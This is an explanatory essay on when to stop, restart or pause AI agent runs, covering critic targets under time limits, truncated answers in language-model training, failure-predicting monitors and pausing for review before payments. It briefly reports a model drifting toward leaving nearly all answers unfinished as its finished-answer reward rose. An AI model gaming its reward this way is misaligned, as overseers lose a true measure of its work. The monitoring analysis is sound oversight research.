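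Many training methods use a critic, a model that estimates the reward still to come from each state. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the critic learns the wrong values if it treats a time limit as a true ending. They recommend this target for its estimates:

- r, if the task has really ended
- r + γ v(s′), otherwise, including when time runs out

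Here r is the reward just received, v(s′) is the critic's estimate for the next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose an agent would succeed 60% of the time from a certain state, but a time limit ends a third of its attempts just as it gets there. If those attempts count as zero, the critic learns a value of 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4. If the critic replaces the zero with its own estimate of what would have followed, it can learn the correct value of 0.6.

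In one of Pardo and colleagues' tests, an agent moved around a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in another. Each training attempt ended after three steps. An agent that treated this limit as a true ending learned to head for the nearest reward, while one trained with the corrected target learned to head for the larger reward. The same correction let a simulated one-legged robot learn to hop for at least a million steps from training attempts of only 200 steps.

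If the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues instead tell the agent how much time remains. Knowing this, one robot learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance, which made sense only because the attempt was about to end.

The correction applies to any early stop that doesn't come from the task itself, so it could also cover stops by a monitor. However, it depends on reliable estimates of what would have happened next. If a monitor stops the agent every time it reaches a certain situation, no run continues past that point, so there are no outcomes to check the critic's estimate against.

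### Punish the unfinished answer or ignore it?

Developers training language models usually punish answers that reach a length limit. *DAPO* (2025) argues that this punishes sound reasoning merely for being long, and tests leaving such answers out of the update. But in the later *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), punishing unfinished answers reduced the model's token use without harming its further progress, and leaving them out didn't help.

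The length of the limit may explain part of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that leaving out unfinished answers helped when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, made little difference at 24,000 and hurt at 32,000. A short limit cuts off many good answers, so penalizing every unfinished answer adds a lot of noise. With a longer limit, an unfinished answer is more likely to be bad.

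But a model that faces no penalty for running out of space has little reason to finish. *VL Norm* (2025) reports that leaving out unfinished answers produced the longest answers of all the methods it compared. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, worked out why this can go badly wrong. If both the model and its critic learn only from finished answers, and the critic is accurate, training no longer maximises the average reward. It maximises

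E[reward | the answer was finished].

Suppose one version of a model finishes 90% of its answers with an average reward of 0.5, and another finishes 10% with an average of 0.8. If unfinished answers count as zero, the first averages 0.45 and the second 0.08. But training on finished answers alone favours the second. This is the same error as reporting the 80% success rate from a log that leaves out stopped runs.

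Zhou and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on programming problems. The reward on finished answers rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. When they let the critic learn from every answer but still updated the model only on finished ones, the model left fewer answers unfinished and earned a higher reward overall. Its performance still dropped suddenly late in training, so they made further changes to steady the critic.

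Leaving out unfinished answers can also leave too little data to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good answers reached the length limit. Discarding them removed most of each batch, and learning stalled without any obvious error. Raising the limit solved the problem.

Stopping runs by mistake during training can discourage exploration. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) tested a rule that cuts off runs that seem to have stopped making progress. The more often the rule cut off runs by mistake, the less credit the model's early exploratory actions received, because the runs ended before those actions could lead to rewards. An agent trained this way might learn to skip the reading and searching that make success possible.

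Random cut-offs avoid this bias if the trainer knows their probabilities. *PS-PPO* (2026) updates a model on randomly shortened answers and gives more weight to the later words that are kept, so that on average the update equals one based on the full answers. As with flagged runs, every position must have some chance of being kept.

Some systems avoid losing the outcome by pausing long runs instead of ending them. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a training system that saves an interrupted run and resumes it later. The system doesn't reward or penalize the interruption, and it doesn't train on the run until the run has finished.

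But the model may have changed by then, and developers often discard runs that an outdated version began. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that the problems a model solves less often tend to produce more outdated runs. Discarding the most outdated runs first may therefore remove the hardest problems. In one experiment, doing so raised the training reward, perhaps only because easier problems were left.

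## When is it worth stopping a run early?

Stopping a run gives up whatever chance of success it had left, so it pays only if the developer can put the saved steps to better use. One use is a fresh attempt at the same task. If the agent may take at most B steps on task x, and R(x, b) is the chance that a new attempt succeeds within b steps, the rule is to restart when

R(x, B − t) > V(h_t),

where V(h_t) is the chance of success from the present position. Shen and colleagues, who measured V by restarting coding agents, estimate R by counting how many ordinary runs succeeded within b steps. In the matplotlib run, V fell from 28% to almost nothing at step 6. The agent had solved that task in at least two of eight ordinary attempts, and a new attempt would have had 94 of the 100 steps left. Restarting would have been the better bet.

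### Waiting for a decisive test

The rule compares restarting now with never restarting, but the developer can also wait and decide later. Suppose a run has reached step 20 of 100 with a 45% chance of success, and a fresh attempt with the remaining 80 steps has a 50% chance. Under the rule, the developer should restart. But the agent is about to run a test that it has a 50% chance of passing. The run's chance of success rises to 85% if the agent passes and falls to 5% if it fails, in which case the developer can still restart.

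| Test at step | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure | Fresh attempt's chance by then | Success rate if the developer waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 85% | 5% | 45% | 65% |
| 30 | 50% | 40% | 45% | 47.5% |
| 70 | 85% | 5% | 10% | 47.5% |

In the first row, waiting succeeds in 65% of cases (half of 85% plus half of 45%), compared with 50% for restarting at once. Waiting isn't worthwhile if the test reveals little (second row) or comes so late that it leaves no time for a new attempt (third row).

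In general, the best achievable chance of success is

W(h_t) = max{R(x, B − t), E[W(h_{t+1}) | h_t]},

with W equal to the outcome Y at the end of the run. The developer should continue as long as the second term is larger. This version allows one restart.

How long to wait before restarting depends on when the agent normally succeeds. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, prove that no fixed restart time suits every agent. One agent might always need 21 steps, while another either succeeds within five or never does. After 20 steps without success, and with 20 left, their records may look the same. The slow agent should continue, because it will succeed at the next step and doesn't have enough steps left to start again, but the fast one should restart. A coding agent that spends its first 20 steps reading is more like the slow agent, so the lack of a working patch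 by then is a poor reason to restart.

### Accurate alarms, worse results

Whether restarting flagged runs helps depends on how often fresh attempts succeed, as well as on the monitor's accuracy. Suppose half of 100 runs will fail, and a monitor with 90% accuracy flags 45 of the failing runs and five of the successful ones. Restarting all 50 loses five successes and gains one for each fresh attempt that succeeds. The success rate falls by five percentage points if no fresh attempts succeed and rises by 35 if 80% of them do. Jain and Vedam report this same range for a monitor whose accuracy stays at 90%.

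On 19 selected issues from the mathematics library SymPy, restarting after 16 of 30 model calls seemed to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt on one task. A second model's success rate fell by 42.29 points. None of the 103 comparisons between continuing and restarting had enough data to certify which was better.

An intervention can also fall short of a full restart. If an agent fails a share f of its tasks, and stepping in rescues a share r of failing runs but spoils a share d of successful ones, it helps only when

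f × r > (1 − f) × d.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) puts the break-even failure rate in one setting at 74%. By this formula, an intervention there was almost three times as likely to spoil a successful run as to rescue a failing one. Interventions helped or made no difference for a model that failed 85.3% of the time, and did the most harm where agents usually succeeded. Forbidding interventions before a minimum step recovered two to three points.

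### Stopping to save money

StopLoss, the monitor from Liang and colleagues, ends runs without replacing them. It averages the failure scores of five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 61,315 excerpts from coding runs. To set the stopping threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers took the highest score in each of 90 successful runs and chose a value that would have stopped at most four of them, just under the 5% target.

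They judge the result by cost per retained solve, which is total spending on runs and monitoring divided by the number of successful runs that the monitor lets finish. Let g be the share of running costs that stopping saves, m the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and r the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. Compared with finishing every run, stopping multiplies the cost per solve by

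(1 − g + m) / (1 − r),

so it saves money only if g > m + r.

Liang and colleagues tested StopLoss with two agents on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, and compared it with general-purpose models acting as judges:

| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Cost per solve, StopLoss | Cost per solve, best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% | +8.4% |
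| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% | +10.3% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% | 0.0% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% | −29.0% |

On the Verified runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 ranked failures better than any other monitor in the study, with an AUROC of 0.747 among excerpts at similar accumulated cost. Its stops saved 16.0% of the running costs and ended 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. But its checks cost 44.9% as much as the runs, so the cost per solve rose by 35%. A StopLoss check costs about $0.0002, while an Opus 5 check cost about $0.08 on these runs. On Pro, where the runs were more expensive, Opus 5 lowered the cost per solve by 26.5%.

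StopLoss far exceeded its 5% target for false stops on the Pro runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. It stopped 70 of 213 runs, 40 of which would have succeeded. The threshold came from runs on a different benchmark. Successful runs are also longer on Pro, with a median of 16 steps compared with 13 on Verified, so the monitor has more chances to stop one by mistake. But the extra length adds only one check to a typical run, so successful Pro runs probably also get higher failure scores.

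The cost per solve still fell by 24% there, because net spending fell by 45% and the number of solved tasks by 28%. That is a good trade for a developer with plenty of similar tasks to spend the savings on, but not for one who needs these particular tasks solved. If a solved task is worth v times what it costs on average, stopping pays only when

g > m + v × r.

Stopping early is worth it for these runs only if v is below about 1.6. A company whose bug fixes are worth twice what they cost would do better to let every run finish.

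The 4.5% saving on Verified is also fragile. It would disappear if monitoring cost about four times the estimate. In a replay of all 499 Verified runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss correctly stopped eight failing runs, and three of those stops accounted for two-thirds of the running costs the eight avoided.

### Holding back the alarm

A monitor can allow for late evidence simply by raising no alarms early in a run. The FailFast–RestartSmart monitor raises none for the first 20 steps, and *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that this delay gave the best balance. The monitor reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps, and after the delay it needs several unfavourable scores before it stops a run. Even 20 steps would have been slightly too short for the matplotlib agent, which made its first edit at step 23.

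At a 5% false-stop target, the monitor stopped 67 of 500 test runs by Qwen3.6-27B, of which 51 were failing and 16 would have succeeded. This saved 20.4% of the tokens and reduced the tokens used per solved task by about 16%. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4% of the tokens at the same target, so cutting off long runs accounted for much of the benefit, but not all of it.

A fixed delay is the same for every task, whereas the predictor in *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) abstains until it is confident. It estimates an unfinished run's chance of success by comparing the run with finished successes and failures on the same task. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, it stops the run only if that chance is above 90% or below 10%. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, it stopped 45% of runs, correctly predicted the outcome of 84% of those, and saved 20% of all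 steps. On BFCL, a test of tool use, it stopped 37% of runs, correctly predicted the outcome of 90% of those, and saved 16% of all steps.

Lowering the threshold to 0.8 roughly doubled the savings, but accuracy fell to 74% and 77%. On AgentClinic, a set of simulated medical cases, the predictions were little better than chance at any threshold, yet at 0.8 the predictor stopped a quarter of the runs. Abstaining therefore reduces the harm from a weak predictor but doesn't eliminate it. The method also requires finished runs of the same task, which a developer has during training but often lacks in ordinary use.

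Gill and colleagues used the predictor to train Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench, with 16 attempts per task. When it stopped a run, the model received the predicted outcome as its reward:

| Training method | Computation saved | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Every run finishes | 0% | 35.0% |
| Threshold 0.8, four runs in 16 always finish | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Threshold 0.8, any run may stop | 47.3% | 31.9% |
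| Threshold 0.7, any run may stop | 63.0% | 28.3% |

In the last two rows, the predictor could also use another model's finished runs from the start. The model being trained solved 20.8% of tasks before training, so the version that saved 47.3% of the computation kept 78% of ordinary training's improvement. Gill and colleagues call its performance comparable to ordinary training because the difference is within one standard deviation. With only three training runs per method, though, a real loss of three points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

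### Restarting within the same budget

Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarts by replaying 147,002 recorded coding runs. In their main comparison, a restart comes after an agent has used 20,000 of its 75,000 tokens, which leaves 55,000 for the new attempt. Restarting the runs that a monitor scored lowest solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same share at random. But in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and threshold, letting every run continue solved more tasks than either kind of restart and used fewer tokens.

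The monitor beat random restarts almost entirely by leaving runs on easy tasks alone. Its choice between attempts at the same task changed the result by between −0.11 and +0.24 points. This explains why continuing worked better than restarting. If a monitor can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task, the run it stops is about as promising as any other attempt, and has already done 20,000 tokens of useful reading that a new attempt would have to repeat with less budget.

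Keeping some of the old work helps. When Wang and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm, the agent starts again with a fresh step limit and without its earlier conversation, but it can inspect and apply the code edits from the stopped run. With a false-stop target of 25%, the monitor stopped 194 of the 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, including 80 that would have succeeded. Their percentages come to these counts:

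| New attempt | Successes lost (of 80) | Failures rescued (of 114) | Net gain | Extra tokens overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 22 | 23 | 1 | 18% |
| With the old edits available | 7 | 33 | 26 | 44% |

The success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% with the edits, but only to 66.8% without them. Timing also mattered, because saving the edits at the moment of the alarm caught some repairs half finished, and 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs then failed. Letting the agent make its next edit and then waiting for five steps without another reduced this to 8.8%.

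Restarting from scratch can also work if the developer knows when to do it. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a controller restarted each failing run once a fresh attempt's chance of success exceeded V by at least 10 points. On the affected tasks, success rose from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step that an AI judge had labelled as the first mistake lowered success by three to eight points, and restarting every run at step 10 lowered it by seven. Using the judges' labels lowered success partly because the newest judges also flagged most of the successful runs, so a controller would have restarted those too.

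In a check of the calculation, 240 real restarts from the measured points succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. The gain is still an upper limit for practical monitors, which can't measure V by restarting every run hundreds of times. The calculation also assumes that the controller never restarts a run that is going to succeed.

It may be best to let research agents finish a run before deciding whether to start over. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues compared two ways of using an agent's stated confidence. One made the agent pause and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80 during a run. The other let it finish, then started a new run if its final confidence was below 90, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, retrying after completion gave higher accuracy with both models on all three question sets.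 Of the answers with a final confidence below 90, 88% were wrong. The experiment didn't test ending runs midway, but a controller that ended them would have to rely on mid-run confidence, which is a much weaker signal than final confidence.

### Choosing tasks instead of stopping runs

A developer with many tasks and a limited token budget can also spend the tokens on other tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs to compare stopping bad runs with choosing tasks well. Their allocation method keeps a running estimate of each task's success rate, starting from another model's results, and favours tasks with a high chance of success per token. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 162 of 500 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it attempted them in turn. The replay gave the method each task's average token use, which a developer would have to estimate for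 new tasks.

On 250 tasks with the model Laguna-XS.2, stopping runs after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks well, and no more than attempting them in turn. Adding the monitor to the allocation method reduced the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which could be chance.

The researchers then simulated better monitors. Stopping runs early helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million, and real early monitors score far lower. A smaller budget probably requires a better monitor because the agent is still working on easy tasks, where most runs succeed and a stop is likely to be a mistake. On the SWE-rebench data, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

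### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare stopping early with different alternatives. StopLoss saves money compared with running every task once to the end. But a monitor can produce such a saving just by recognising hard tasks, and a developer could then save more by not starting those tasks. Liang and colleagues have one run per task and agent, so their data cannot show how much of the saving comes from recognising bad runs.

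The remaining budget also matters. Shen and colleagues restarted at step 7 of 100 on average, which left almost all the steps for the new attempt. Srinivasan and colleagues restarted after using more than a quarter of the tokens. Wang and colleagues gave each new attempt a full set of steps, which makes success more likely but uses more steps in total.

A weaker agent fails more often, so a monitor has more failing runs to stop, and those failures are often easier to spot. But its new attempts are also less likely to succeed. Restarting at the points in a run that Shen and colleagues measured raised success by only five percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34% of tasks, compared with 13 for the stronger Qwen3.6-27B.

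Studies also account for token use differently. Restarting with the old edits raised the number of solved tasks by about 8% but token use by 44%, so each solved task took about a third more tokens. Wang and colleagues' restarts therefore help someone who wants the highest success rate, but they make results worse by the measure that Liang and colleagues use for StopLoss.

### When continuing could do lasting harm

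So far, a run that continues has risked only time and money. If it could also do irreversible harm, the developer should stop it sooner. Let L be the cost of the harm, counted in successful runs, and ρ the extra chance of that harm from continuing instead of restarting. The rule becomes to restart when

R(x, B − t) > V(h_t) − ρL.

If continuing a run adds a 1% chance of a harm as bad as losing 20 successes, the success chance a fresh attempt needs to justify restarting falls by 20 percentage points. A run with a 60% chance of success is then worth restarting if a fresh attempt has more than a 40% chance. Waiting for a decisive test also becomes less attractive if the harmful step might come before the test.

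The developer can often pause the run for a review instead of ending it. Suppose an agent is about to make a payment. Apart from the risk of a wrong payment, finishing the run is worth $70 on average. A wrong payment costs $2,000. A review costs $3 and catches 90% of wrong payments. The average value of each choice depends on the chance that this payment is wrong:

| Chance the payment is wrong | Continue | Pause for review | End the run |
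|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $68 | $67 | $0 |
| 2% | $30 | $63 | $0 |
| 10% | −$130 | $47 | $0 |
| 40% | −$730 | −$13 | $0 |

Without a reviewer, the developer should end the run once the risk exceeds 3.5%. With a reviewer, pausing is best from about 0.17% to 33.5%, and ending the run is best only above that. A false alarm costs $3 if the run pauses and $70 if it ends, so an alarm that leads to a pause can trigger at a much lower risk. A run that passes review can also finish, so the developer still learns its outcome.

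Pausing works only if the situation can wait for the reviewer. Twenty reviews in one run would cost $60, almost as much as finishing the run is worth, so it makes sense to pause before the payment but not at every step.
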